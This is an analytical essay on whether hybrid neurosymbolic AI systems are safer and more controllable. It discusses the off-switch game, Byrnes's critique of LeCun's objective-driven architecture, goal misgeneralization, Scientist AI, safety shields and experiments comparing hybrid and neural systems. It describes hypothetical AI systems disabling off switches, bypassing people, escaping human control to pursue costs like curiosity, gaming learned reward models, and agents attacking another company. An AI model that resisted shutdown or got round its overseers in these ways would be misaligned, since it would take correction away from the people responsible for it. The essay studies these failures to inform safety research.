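| Objective | Leave the switch | Disable it | Robot switches itself off | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries only | 90 | 98 | 0 | Disable |
| 20 points off for disabling the switch | 90 | 78 | 0 | Leave |
| Same penalty, but 1,000 deliveries expected | 900 | 978 | 0 | Disable |
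| Any shutdown scores 100 points | 100 | 98 | 100 | Leave, or switch itself off |

A 20-point penalty for disabling the off switch deters the robot when it has 100 deliveries to make but not when it has 1,000, because the expected loss from a shutdown grows with the size of the job while the penalty stays fixed. Compensating the robot for a shutdown removes its reason to resist, but then it can earn a full score by switching itself off and delivering nothing. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), earlier work by Soares and colleagues ran into a similar problem, since it could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

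### A robot that is unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues propose giving a robot the objective of benefiting people while leaving it unsure what would benefit them. The delivery planner treats a shutdown as a random event that reduces the number of deliveries it makes. But people usually switch a robot off because it is about to do something they don't want, so a robot with the proposed objective can learn something useful from their decision.

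In the game, the robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off. A shutdown is worth 0 to the person, and the action is worth *U*, an amount the robot doesn't know.

Suppose the robot assigns a 90% probability that the action is worth 100 and a 10% probability that it does damage worth −50. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.9 × 100 = 90, which is 5 more than acting at once.

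Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is perfectly rational. If the robot is also uncertain whether the action is good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

The result becomes weaker when people make mistakes. If the person in the example decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 90 − 95*e*, and the robot should act without her once *e* is above about 5%. If the robot were certain that the action was worth 100, any chance of a mistake would make it bypass her. If it put the risk of damage at 30% instead, it would wait as long as her error rate was below about 18%.

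For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the advantage of waiting:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises with the action's value. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and her decisions closely follow the action's value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

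A robot is sometimes right to bypass people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But the same calculation could lead a machine to treat adults the same way if it was too confident about what they wanted.

Engineers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original result as a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that such a robot loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from, so the balance is probably harder to strike in more capable systems.

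The guarantee that the robot has no reason to avoid a shutdown needs all of these conditions:

- The robot's objective is to benefit the person, even though it doesn't know exactly what would.
- The person decides correctly, or the robot is uncertain enough to make up for her mistakes.
- Asking her costs nothing.
- She knows everything relevant that the robot knows.
- There is one decision, and her response is the only further evidence the robot can get about what she wants.

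The last condition matters because a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption about knowledge. In one of their examples, an assistant has code for deleting files on a person's computer. The person knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

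| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, since on version 1.0 it does harm on average. This gives an expected value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant waits only with the new code and runs the old code at once, because the old code can at worst fail harmlessly. So even though the assistant shares the person's goal and she is perfectly rational, the best policy sometimes has the assistant act without her approval.

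Garber and colleagues also show that the obvious remedies can make the assistant defer less often. These include giving the person more information, giving the assistant less, and allowing limited communication between them. If the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, it can safely leave every decision to the person. That condition is hard to meet for a system that reads millions of documents or thinks much faster than people.

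*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version of the off-switch problem in which a person signals her preferences and a robot estimates them with a machine-learning model. If she is not fully rational, the robot will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain about her preferences. The paper concludes that engineers shouldn't build such systems from models that ignore uncertainty.

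These results give some support to explicit objectives, because an engineer who writes the objective can include uncertainty in it. The uncertainty has to be about what people want. The delivery robot could be very unsure how many deliveries it will make and still disable the switch, because it has no doubt that only deliveries matter. The results therefore depend mostly on the condition that the robot wants to benefit people. That condition is an assumption of the game, which doesn't show how to build such a robot.

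### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

LeCun has proposed a design that relies on its objective for much of its safety. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The complaint about fine-tuning is that it adjusts a language model on a limited set of examples, so nobody can be sure what the model will do with the many prompts those examples don't cover.

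His alternative, which he calls objective-driven AI, plans each action explicitly. The modules that LeCun (2023) lists in earlier slides work together roughly as follows:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module gives those states a score, and a lower score is better.
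5. The actor changes the actions to reduce the cost, and the cycle repeats.

A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules for each task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* says that LeCun assumes every module is differentiable. This would let the system calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost, so it wouldn't have to try actions blindly.

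Some of the costs describe the task and others are guardrails. A delivery robot might have a cost for each undelivered parcel and a much higher one for moving fast near a person. The robot evaluates these costs whenever it plans, so a guardrail influences its behaviour more directly than a written instruction influences a language model's. But if the guardrail is one cost among several, a large enough task cost can outweigh it, as happened with the 20-point penalty for disabling the switch. Engineers could avoid this by making the guardrail a strict limit.

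LeCun doesn't regard the design as neurosymbolic. According to Scientific American, he has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, and his world model predicts learned lists of numbers instead of named symbols. The design is still a hybrid in the wider sense, because engineers design the planning procedure and at least part of the objective. This makes it a useful test of whether explicit planning helps when the planner doesn't work on readable symbols.

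Byrnes examined the safety claims in detail in a 2023 post, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He concentrates on the intrinsic cost, the part of LeCun's cost module that calculates a single number for the system's "discomfort" and isn't changed by learning. A second part, the critic, learns to predict the future intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could include pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure in human company, but doesn't say how to program any of them.

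According to Byrnes, the first three costs would give the system reasons to escape human control. A robot that avoids "hunger" by keeping its battery charged has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it, and a curious robot has a reason to make sure they can't confine it to dull work. He adds that curiosity may be essential for learning, and that removing these costs wouldn't be enough because useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives.

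The social costs are supposed to counteract this, so Byrnes imagines how engineers might build them. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze its weights and put it in the cost module. The robot could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. Byrnes doesn't claim that it would do exactly this, but he expects some failure like it.

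The rating network may wrongly score situations unlike those in its training videos, and the critic, which is also learned, may wrongly estimate the future cost of unfamiliar plans. The planner makes both problems worse because it searches for plans with good scores, including plans that score well only because of these errors. Suppose the rating network is badly wrong about one plan in a million. A test on 10,000 random plans has a 99% chance of finding no such error. A planner that considers ten million plans will come across about ten of these errors, and it will rank any plan that the network wrongly rates as excellent at the top.

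A natural reply is to penalise plans unlike anything in the training data. Byrnes sees a promising idea in this but thinks the most obvious versions would cripple the system's ability to learn new things and do research.

Readers of the post suggested other repairs. One pointed out that the cost module would probably receive the world model's internal numbers rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that people would then have to label states they couldn't read. If somebody feels physically well but is distressed, for example, the right label might depend on which of these the system is representing at that moment. The meanings of the numbers would also shift as the world model learned, while the cost module stayed the same. Another reader suggested training separate networks to translate the numbers into text, and slowing the world model's learning so that people could keep up. *H-JEPA might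 be technically alignable in a modified form* grew out of the same discussion and proposes changes to the architecture.

A guardrail against hurting people needs a stable representation of "person" and "hurt". The design doesn't use symbols, and its world model's numbers don't provide a representation that people can read. Named symbols would at least give each concept a fixed location, but they would still need to have the intended meanings, which would bring back the problem of reasoning shortcuts.

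Byrnes does see an advantage in separate modules. Even if the world model and the critic each consist of a trillion unreadable numbers, engineers know which is which, what each is for and how training changes it, so they can intervene on one without the other. When a reader objected that the modules' labels can mislead because planning and values may end up in other modules, Byrnes answered that he could call the reward function "function #5829" and still explain step by step why the system would try to kill people. His argument doesn't depend on the labels, so in that respect it passes Wentworth's test of removing them.

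Byrnes thinks a good cost function could probably, in principle, make a brain-like system kind, since people are sometimes kind. LeCun treats safety as an engineering problem, like making aircraft safe, that people can solve as they build. Byrnes thinks it has to be solved first, because otherwise researchers might discover, and perhaps publish, how to build powerful and callous systems before anyone knows how to build friendly ones. He argues persuasively that the guardrails are the hard part of the design, but his predictions about what goes wrong are less certain because he had to invent most of the details of the cost module himself.

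LeCun has since founded AMI Labs to build systems of this kind. In March, AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) announced $1.03 billion in funding and promised systems that can reason and plan and are "controllable and safe". In an April lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun defined a world model as something that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. The university's report describes such models as crucial to safe action. In June, he said the approach could lead to "considerably more intelligent systems", perhaps as intelligent as people, though not within a year, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). These statements don't specify what the guardrail costs would be, which is what Byrnes had asked.

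In an interview published in October, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents with AI agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. He explained that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He may well be right that better sandboxes would have prevented the attack. But if the agents attacked another company while doing what they were asked, the attack illustrates the problem with stated objectives, because the people who set the task didn't want it done that way. A more capable planner would be better at finding unwanted methods like this, so its guardrails would have to exclude them.

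### Goals that nobody wrote down

The delivery robot looks dangerous compared with a system that has no goals, but a capable neural network may have goals too, because training can give it one that nobody wrote down. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it had to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It was still good at running and jumping, but it had learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin.

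No line of code contained the goal "reach the end", so nobody could have found the mistake by reading the program, the way they could with the delivery robot's objective. The researchers found the mistake by moving the coin. With a more capable system in a more complicated environment, researchers might not know what to change to reveal a similar mistake.

Omohundro's argument also covers systems without explicit planners. He writes that the drives will appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design". In a talk on the same paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro goes further and claims that learning and self-improvement will lead almost every sufficiently powerful system to the same architecture. If he is right, leaving out the planner only delays the danger, because a powerful enough network would develop one. Nobody has proved his claim, but language-model agents already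 make and carry out plans without a separate symbolic planner.

An explicit objective also doesn't guarantee that the system pursues only that objective. In LeCun's design, the critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost, and the actor may follow the critic's mistakes. Researchers worry too that a trained world model could contain a hidden planner with its own goals. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely in systems with separate modules for planning and prediction, and that engineers could reduce the risk further. If so, a dedicated planning module might make hidden goals less common, which would count in favour of explicit planning.

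Explicit goals seem more dangerous than no goals, but probably less dangerous than equally ambitious goals hidden in a neural network. Which comparison applies depends on whether the system already plans. Adding a planner to an image classifier creates a new risk, but if the planner replaces a language-model agent that already plans, it mostly changes where people can look for the goal.

### Whether hybrids would bring dangerous systems sooner

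Another objection is that hybrids could bring dangerous capabilities sooner if they fix deep learning's unreliable reasoning and its need for huge amounts of data, as their advocates say they would.

Many people in the field present hybrids as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Scientific American reports that IBM backs neurosymbolic methods for this reason, and that most respondents to a survey by a leading AI association thought neural networks alone would not be enough to match human intelligence. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, says that a flexible "conductor" able to coordinate neural and symbolic parts in any subject "would be AGI for me". Mao's picture system reached 92% accuracy with 1% of a pure network's training data. If more powerful systems needed similarly little data, many more groups would be able to build them, including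 groups that take less care.

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, argued in a well-known essay that methods using large amounts of data and computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. He told a magazine that adding a hand-crafted symbolic part is "probably a mistake". If he is right, hybrids won't speed up dangerous capabilities, but they will probably also fail to compete with less readable systems. Anyone who wants hybrids to replace pure networks has to hope that they are at least as capable, and therefore has to accept some risk that they will speed up dangerous capabilities.

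Hybrids may be worth building even if they bring dangerous capabilities a little sooner. If companies are going to build systems of a certain capability anyway, it is better that they build ones people can check and stop. Earlier arrival is a much stronger objection if hybrids make systems more capable without making them more controllable, for instance by giving a language model a better planner but no better guardrails. The objection is somewhat weaker now that language-model agents can carry out serious attacks, because part of the danger has arrived without hybrids, unless "hybrid" is defined broadly enough to include those agents.

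### Explicit reasoning without a goal

If explicit reasoning is useful and explicit goals are risky, engineers could try to build systems that reason explicitly but have no explicit goals. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, proposes such a design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to understand the world without trying to change it. A world model generates theories to explain observations, and a separate part uses those theories to answer questions. In 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

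Scientist AI should give probabilities that take several theories into account, instead of relying on the likeliest one. Suppose an agent proposes a plan, and two theories fit the evidence. One is 70% likely and implies a 0.1% chance of serious harm. The other is 30% likely and implies a 20% chance. The estimated risk is 0.1% under the likelier theory alone, but 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 6%, when both are included. If the limit is 1%, the plan would be allowed under the first estimate and blocked under the second.

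Bengio and his colleagues suggest using the system in this way as a guardrail for other AI agents, as well as for scientific research. The guardrail would work much like a shield, with a learned model and estimated probabilities instead of a hand-written abstraction and a proof. It could cover harms that nobody can define precisely enough for a shield, but it would lack a shield's guarantee.

One objection is that people can easily turn a question-answering system into an agent. They can ask it how many deliveries each of 1,000 plans would produce, then carry out the plan with the highest number. Scientist AI would correctly answer 98 for the plan that disables the switch, and would then be serving as the world model of an ordinary planner. The design can keep the system from pursuing its own goals, but people can still supply them, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents.

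The system's answers can also affect what they predict. If it announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. If training rewards accuracy after people have read the answers, it could therefore favour answers that influence readers. Engineers can reduce this risk by training only on events that the answers couldn't have affected, or by asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Answers to the second kind of question are harder to check, because people do see them.

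Training may also fail to produce the intended system. Considering every plausible theory takes far too much computation, so a neural network would have to approximate the probabilities. It could learn unintended goals or meanings, as other networks do. A guardrail especially needs an accurate representation of "harm". It might rarely misjudge ordinary plans, but an agent that keeps searching until the guardrail accepts a plan is likely to find one that it misjudges.

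## Experiments that compare hybrid and neural systems

Researchers could test whether a hybrid is safer than a neural network by running both on the same tasks and counting the harmful actions. They have compared the two kinds of system many times, but have mostly counted completed tasks and correct answers.

### How often researchers measure safety

Colelough and Regli, in *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*, searched five databases for neurosymbolic research published since 2020 and found 1,428 papers. They removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, then nearly all of those without public code, which left 158. Of these, 44 (28%) dealt with explainability or trustworthiness and 99 (63%) with learning and inference. A paper could belong to several categories.

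The share that measured safety is probably well below 28%. Colelough and Regli have no separate category for safety, and their category for trust is broad. It includes research on keeping summaries factual and a test of whether AI understands the humour in *New Yorker* cartoon captions. On the other hand, they excluded 225 papers that had no public code, and these may have included safety work that companies kept private.

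*Responsible Reasoning*, a review submitted to the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*, asks a narrower question. It looks for technical work that applies principles such as robustness, privacy and explainability to neurosymbolic systems. The searches returned about 13,570 results, of which 25 papers qualified. In 21 of them, researchers used neurosymbolic methods to make some other AI system more explainable, fair or robust. Only four applied such a principle to a neurosymbolic system itself, and the review classes none of those four as offering a measure. (One of them has "Measuring Trustworthiness" in its title, so the classification may be too strict.)

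The review suggests that researchers in the field tend to assume the other principles will follow once a system is explainable. It acknowledges that this interpretation could be wrong and that its searches may have missed relevant work. Even if the other principles did follow, this would offer little reassurance, because *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), a survey of research from 2014 to early 2024, rates most of the studies it covers as low or medium-low in explainability.

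Many of the existing comparisons are hard to trust. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, started from 172 papers published between 2017 and 2024 at leading venues for language and vision research. They found that researchers often test a new method on artificial datasets and toy tasks designed around its strengths. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, each method had its own custom tasks or games. On one widely used benchmark, papers reported inconsistent results for the same neural baseline, so a hybrid can appear better because researchers ran the baseline badly.

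### Shields with and without a good model

Shielding allows an unusually clean comparison because researchers can train the same agent with and without a shield. If nothing else differs, any consistent difference in behaviour must come from the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded agents in several scenarios when they introduced shielding. The shielded agents performed at least as well in all of them and learned better in most. Although a shield only removes options, it probably helps because the agent spends fewer attempts on disasters and has more left for learning the task.

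*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar comparison in a grid world with lava. A program calculates the risk of every action in every state, and the shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely slipped into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept slipping in throughout training, so its final reward alone made it look as if it had learned the task well.

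The shields may have worked correctly despite the few remaining violations, because any threshold above zero permits some risk. For example, a limit of 0.1% per episode would allow about ten falls in 10,000 episodes. In another test, an adversary moved around the grid and the designers set the threshold to zero. They calculated the shield for the worst the adversary could do, so the agent didn't have to learn evasion by trial and error. The agent quickly learned to reach the goal and persistently avoided the adversary.

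These results partly repeat what the proofs already guarantee. The experimenters use the same safety property to build the shield and to count violations, and they build the shield from a model of the simulated world. If a shielded agent often violated the property under these conditions, the most likely cause would be a programming error. Experiments are more informative when one of the proofs' assumptions fails.

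One such assumption is that engineers have a good model of the environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does without this assumption. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, gives the probability of each possible next state after each action.) The system estimates these probabilities as the agent learns and periodically updates the shield. The experimenters ran each of 21 configurations 100 times and compared the learned shield with an "oracle" shield. In most environments, the two led to about the same number of violations.

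Updates to the learned shield temporarily reduced performance in three of the environments. When the system first updated the shield, at around 1,000 episodes, the agent's reward fell and then recovered as the agent adapted. With some of the more cautious methods of estimating probabilities, the agent found the goal only along narrow paths. The paper concludes that the agent needs to explore states the shield would not allow.

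This problem is hard to avoid. Suppose a robot has crossed a bridge 20 times without falling. The true risk of a fall could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If the shield allows only actions with a risk below 1%, the robot would need about 300 safe crossings to show that the risk is low enough. But a cautious shield would block crossings after the first 20, so the robot would never collect the rest of the evidence. Engineers can get that evidence from a simulator or supervised trials, or they can accept more risk early in training.

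The other doubtful assumption is that perception is accurate. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* compares a shield that allows for perception errors with shields that assume perfect perception. In its case study, allowing for errors made the agent less likely to reach an unsafe state. The method doesn't need a precise model of how perception errors arise, which makes it more practical.

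This caution can leave an agent with no permitted action. The paper calls this a stuck state, and it can occur even with perfect perception. Suppose a delivery robot can move left, right or ahead, and a blurred picture shows an obstacle in one of those directions, but not which one. Two of the moves are safe, but the shield has to forbid all three because the robot doesn't know which two. Stopping may be acceptable in a corridor but could be dangerous on a motorway.

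Experiments with shields should report stuck runs and unfinished tasks as well as violations, because a robot that freezes at its first unclear image commits no violations. They should also include a stronger neural baseline than an unprotected agent, such as an agent trained with a heavy penalty for each violation and monitored by a second network that predicts danger. Beating an unprotected agent shows that protection helps, but not that the protection has to be symbolic.

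### Right answers from the wrong symbols

A shield also depends on the meanings of the symbols it receives, and a system's final decisions are a poor test of whether those meanings are right. To detect reasoning shortcuts, researchers have to score the decisions (label accuracy) and the symbols (concept accuracy) separately.

Suppose a test set for the hybrid car contains 1,000 pictures. Of these, 600 show neither a red light nor a pedestrian, 250 show only a red light, 100 show only a pedestrian, and 50 show both. The network has learned a shortcut. It outputs "red light" whenever the car should stop, and it never outputs "pedestrian".

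| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct decision to stop or go | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| "Red light" output correct | 900 of 1,000 |
| "Pedestrian" output correct | 850 of 1,000 |
| Pedestrians detected | 0 of 150 |
| Stops for pedestrians after the ambulance edit | 0 of 150 |

Label accuracy is perfect, so the usual test would not reveal the fault. Average concept accuracy is still 87.5%, because most pictures contain no pedestrian and an output that is always false is right about all of those. Researchers would notice the fault only if they checked how many of the pedestrians the network detected, or if they reused the symbols in another task. Concept accuracy can be much lower. If all ten digits are equally common, the network from Marra and colleagues that reads every digit as 0 gets only 10% of them right, although it always satisfies its rule.

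The same doubt applies to systems with more practical aims. Delvecchio and colleagues describe a detector for misleading combinations of pictures and text. It separately estimates the probabilities that the picture was manipulated, that it conflicts with the text, and that it comes from another context. A rule then classifies the item as fake if any of the three is true. This rule has the same form as the car's stop rule, with one more symbol. If the only training signal were the label "fake" or "genuine", the counting formula given earlier would give 7^7 = 823,543 possible assignments of meaning to the symbols. Additional guidance during training would reduce that number.

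The detector scored a few points below a purely neural one, a gap that Delvecchio and colleagues attribute to the neural detector's more advanced vision models. But a journalist can't learn from either score whether "manipulated" is the real reason for a particular verdict. Checking that would require a test set in which people had labeled the manipulated pictures. The benchmark suite mentioned earlier, on concept quality and reasoning shortcuts, is meant to make such measurements easier.

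Some researchers try to avoid manual labelling by having a pretrained vision-language model name a network's internal representations. Marra and colleagues warn that this can carry over the pretrained model's mistakes about meaning. Researchers who then used the same model to grade the symbols would miss those mistakes, so somebody still has to check a sample by hand.

### Symbolic checks on text

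Hybrid systems can also use symbols to check statements written in ordinary language. Delvecchio and colleagues review several such systems, including QA-NatVer, which matches parts of a claim with parts of sentences from a source. It labels the logical relation between each pair (for example, that one implies the other) and uses a small state machine to combine the labels into a verdict. People can read each step of the proof.

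QA-NatVer was notably less accurate than SFAVEL, a neural system for the same task. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the symbols, because QA-NatVer had only a small training set and SFAVEL used a method that needs no labelled data. A related system, TabVer, checks claims against tables and does well on its benchmark but has difficulty matching exact numbers. Another system in this family makes mistakes when adverbs or prepositional phrases change.

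These difficulties mostly arise before any deduction takes place. Suppose a claim reads "the drug cut deaths by nearly half" and the table gives 43%. A checker first has to determine whether "nearly half" covers 43%, and no rule of logic settles that. The experiment by Lenat and Marcus had the same weak point, because a faulty translation would have given Cyc the wrong question.

Using symbolic methods doesn't always reduce accuracy. The JMLR system extracts rules while it identifies relations between people, places and other things mentioned in a document. Delvecchio and colleagues report that it clearly beat a competing neural system on one benchmark and did about as well on others. So the effect of symbolic methods on accuracy depends on the task, the training data and the quality of the neural part.

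Accuracy alone is also not enough to judge a checker that guards a language-model agent. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and the checker is right about 98% of all actions. Its 200 mistakes could be letting through all 100 harmful actions and blocking 100 harmless ones, or stopping every harmful action but blocking 200 harmless ones. Buyers need to know both error rates and how the checker performs when somebody deliberately tries to get past it. A developer's own figure deserves particular caution if the developer also chose the test cases.

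### The robot that stacked blocks

Marcus has cited an experiment from Tufts University as evidence for hybrids. In *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm plays a version of the Tower of Hanoi. The arm has to move a tower of blocks from the left area to the right, one block at a time, using a middle area for temporary storage and never putting a larger block on a smaller one.

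The neural system is π0, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. Duggan and colleagues trained two versions for the task. One received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi" and had to work out the moves itself. The other received the steps of an optimal plan one at a time, so that the experiment could test movement separately from planning.

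In the hybrid, a symbolic planner produces the sequence of moves. A neural detector and a small statistical model then locate the blocks, and separately trained neural networks carry out each movement. All the systems receive camera images and the arm's position.

A logic program inferred a description of the possible moves for the hybrid from 50 demonstrations of ordinary stacking, in which people had labelled the links between situations. Nobody wrote the rules of the game into the hybrid, and its training included no complete games. The neural models trained on 300 episodes, half of them complete games with three blocks.

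| Task | π0, one instruction | π0, given a correct plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one block | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three-block tower | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four-block tower, new to all systems | 0% | 0% | 78% |

Duggan and colleagues report averages over 50 attempts, so the hybrid's true success rate on four blocks could plausibly be from about 65% to 87%. The sample sizes are slightly uncertain because a few of the percentages, including 95%, can't come from exactly 50 attempts. The differences are still far too large to be due to chance.

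Their cause is less clear. A three-block game takes seven moves. If each move succeeded 87% of the time, independently of the others, π0 would finish 0.87^7, or about 38%, of its games; it actually finished 34%. The same calculation for the hybrid, with a 99% success rate per move, gives about 93%, and it actually finished 95%. The difference in handling single blocks could therefore produce nearly the whole gap on the three-block task, without any difference in planning.

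The calculation is rough because π0's failures weren't independent. Many of its games failed within the first four of the 14 steps, and most of the rest succeeded. But Duggan and colleagues also mainly blame poor execution. The model often missed a block, tried again and missed again. The version with perfect plans did worse than the version without them, which would be hard to explain if planning had been the main problem. Much of the hybrid's advantage may therefore come from its neural parts, which were specialised for finding and moving these blocks.

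The four-block result is better evidence for the planner. The four-block game takes 15 moves, and 0.87^15 is about 12%, so if execution errors were the only problem, π0 would have succeeded about six times in 50, but it never did. Both versions appeared to repeat the three-block routine, which starts by moving the top block to the right, although the four-block game requires moving it to the middle.

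One of those versions had received the correct command for that move but carried out the familiar movement anyway. The few successes on this step came when the robot accidentally dropped the block while passing over the middle. A habit from training had more influence than a clear instruction, which is a small example of a problem that matters for control. In the hybrid, the planner's choice determines which movement network runs, so a habit can't override the instruction in the same way, although the movement network can still perform the chosen step badly.

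Marcus interprets the experiment as support for an earlier paper from Apple, which found that language models failed on larger versions of the same puzzle. He writes that the robot models also worked fine on small versions and failed on larger ones. But π0 succeeded in only about a third of the small games, and the diagnosis by Duggan and colleagues points more to clumsy movement than to bad reasoning. Marcus also cautions that the hybrid is "purpose-built" and that the neurosymbolic approach is no panacea.

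Duggan and colleagues also tested language models that can read images, but only on planning, not movement. GPT-5 produced an optimal plan in 84% of 50 cases and an invalid one in the rest, while two much smaller models produced no valid plans. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better. Combining a strong language model with the hybrid's detector and movement networks would have given the hybrid a tougher comparison and shown more directly how much the symbolic planner contributes.

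The hybrid took 34 minutes to train, against more than a day and a half for each version of π0, and used about one-eightieth of the energy. The standard training script for π0 included a conversion meant for a different kind of movement data, and Duggan and colleagues left it on, but they checked that switching it off didn't change the overall pattern of results.

The experiment is evidence about reliability. If a failure could injure somebody, a robot that does what its user asked 95% of the time is safer than one that succeeds 34% of the time. But the experiment doesn't test whether a hybrid would pursue the wrong goal, harm someone to reach its goal, or resist being switched off. The user gives the robot exactly the goal they want, which is to complete the tower. No move would help the robot finish while harming a person, and the robot has no way to interfere with being switched off.

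Duggan and colleagues report success, progress through the game and energy use, but not how often each system broke the rule against putting a larger block on a smaller one. That count would have been closer to a measure of safety, because the rule constrains how the robot may reach its goal. It would have separated robots that failed harmlessly from robots that broke the rule.

### Success in homes and on real hardware

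Other experiments give similar results on more varied tasks. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model looks around a simulated home and writes down the few facts relevant to the task. A symbolic search then finds a sequence of actions. The system completed 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in the VirtualHome simulator and 90.3% to 97.8% in the ALFWorld simulator. The paper reports that a small model with this search was more reliable than a much larger one that handled both perception and planning. This suggests that more capable models don't automatically make the symbolic search unnecessary, at least within the sizes tested.

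The experimenters checked whether the home was in the required final state. This is a strict test of success, but it leaves out much of what matters for safety. For example, a robot told to put a cup in the sink would pass even if it dragged the cup across a sleeping child's face on the way.

*NS-VLA* (2026) compares a hybrid system with a neural one on a real robot arm. The hybrid turns an instruction into a list of basic steps, tracks the current step, and can advance only when the conditions for the next one hold. Each system attempted ten picking, moving and placing tasks, ten times each. The hybrid succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and the neural system in 40.

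If the trials were independent, the true difference would probably lie between about 6 and 34 percentage points. The actual uncertainty is larger because ten repetitions of one task resemble each other more than trials of ten different tasks do. The hybrid still failed in 40% of trials. The paper describes the hybrid as robust and interpretable, but this experiment measured only how often it succeeded.

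Marra and colleagues cite similar earlier results, in which systems with an explicit logical structure learned to sort short lists and then sorted longer ones, or learned to add short numbers and then added longer ones. This matters for safety because accidents often happen in conditions that the training data didn't cover. But in these examples the rule stays the same as the problem grows, since addition works the same way for 20 digits as for two. It is harder to handle a situation where the rule itself stops applying, as when a driver has to cross a solid line to get around a fallen tree. Marra and colleagues therefore want researchers to test how the benefits depend on whether the encoded knowledge is still valid in the new setting.

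### Testing misconduct and correction

The robots and game-playing agents in these experiments had little opportunity to deceive anyone or resist correction, so the results don't show whether hybrids would be less likely to do either. Several proposals include arguments that hybrids would be easier to correct, but these are based on how the systems are designed, not on tests. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, the proposal with the screw-fastening robot, reports no experiment.

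Yang (2026) makes the most specific case in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*. Yang wants systems to pass through several readable checkpoints before they produce an output, so that people can change a value at a checkpoint and be sure the change affects everything after it. A customer-service agent might have a checkpoint for the refund amount. If the agent enters $5,000 for a $50 purchase, a person or a rule can correct the figure before the agent issues the refund.

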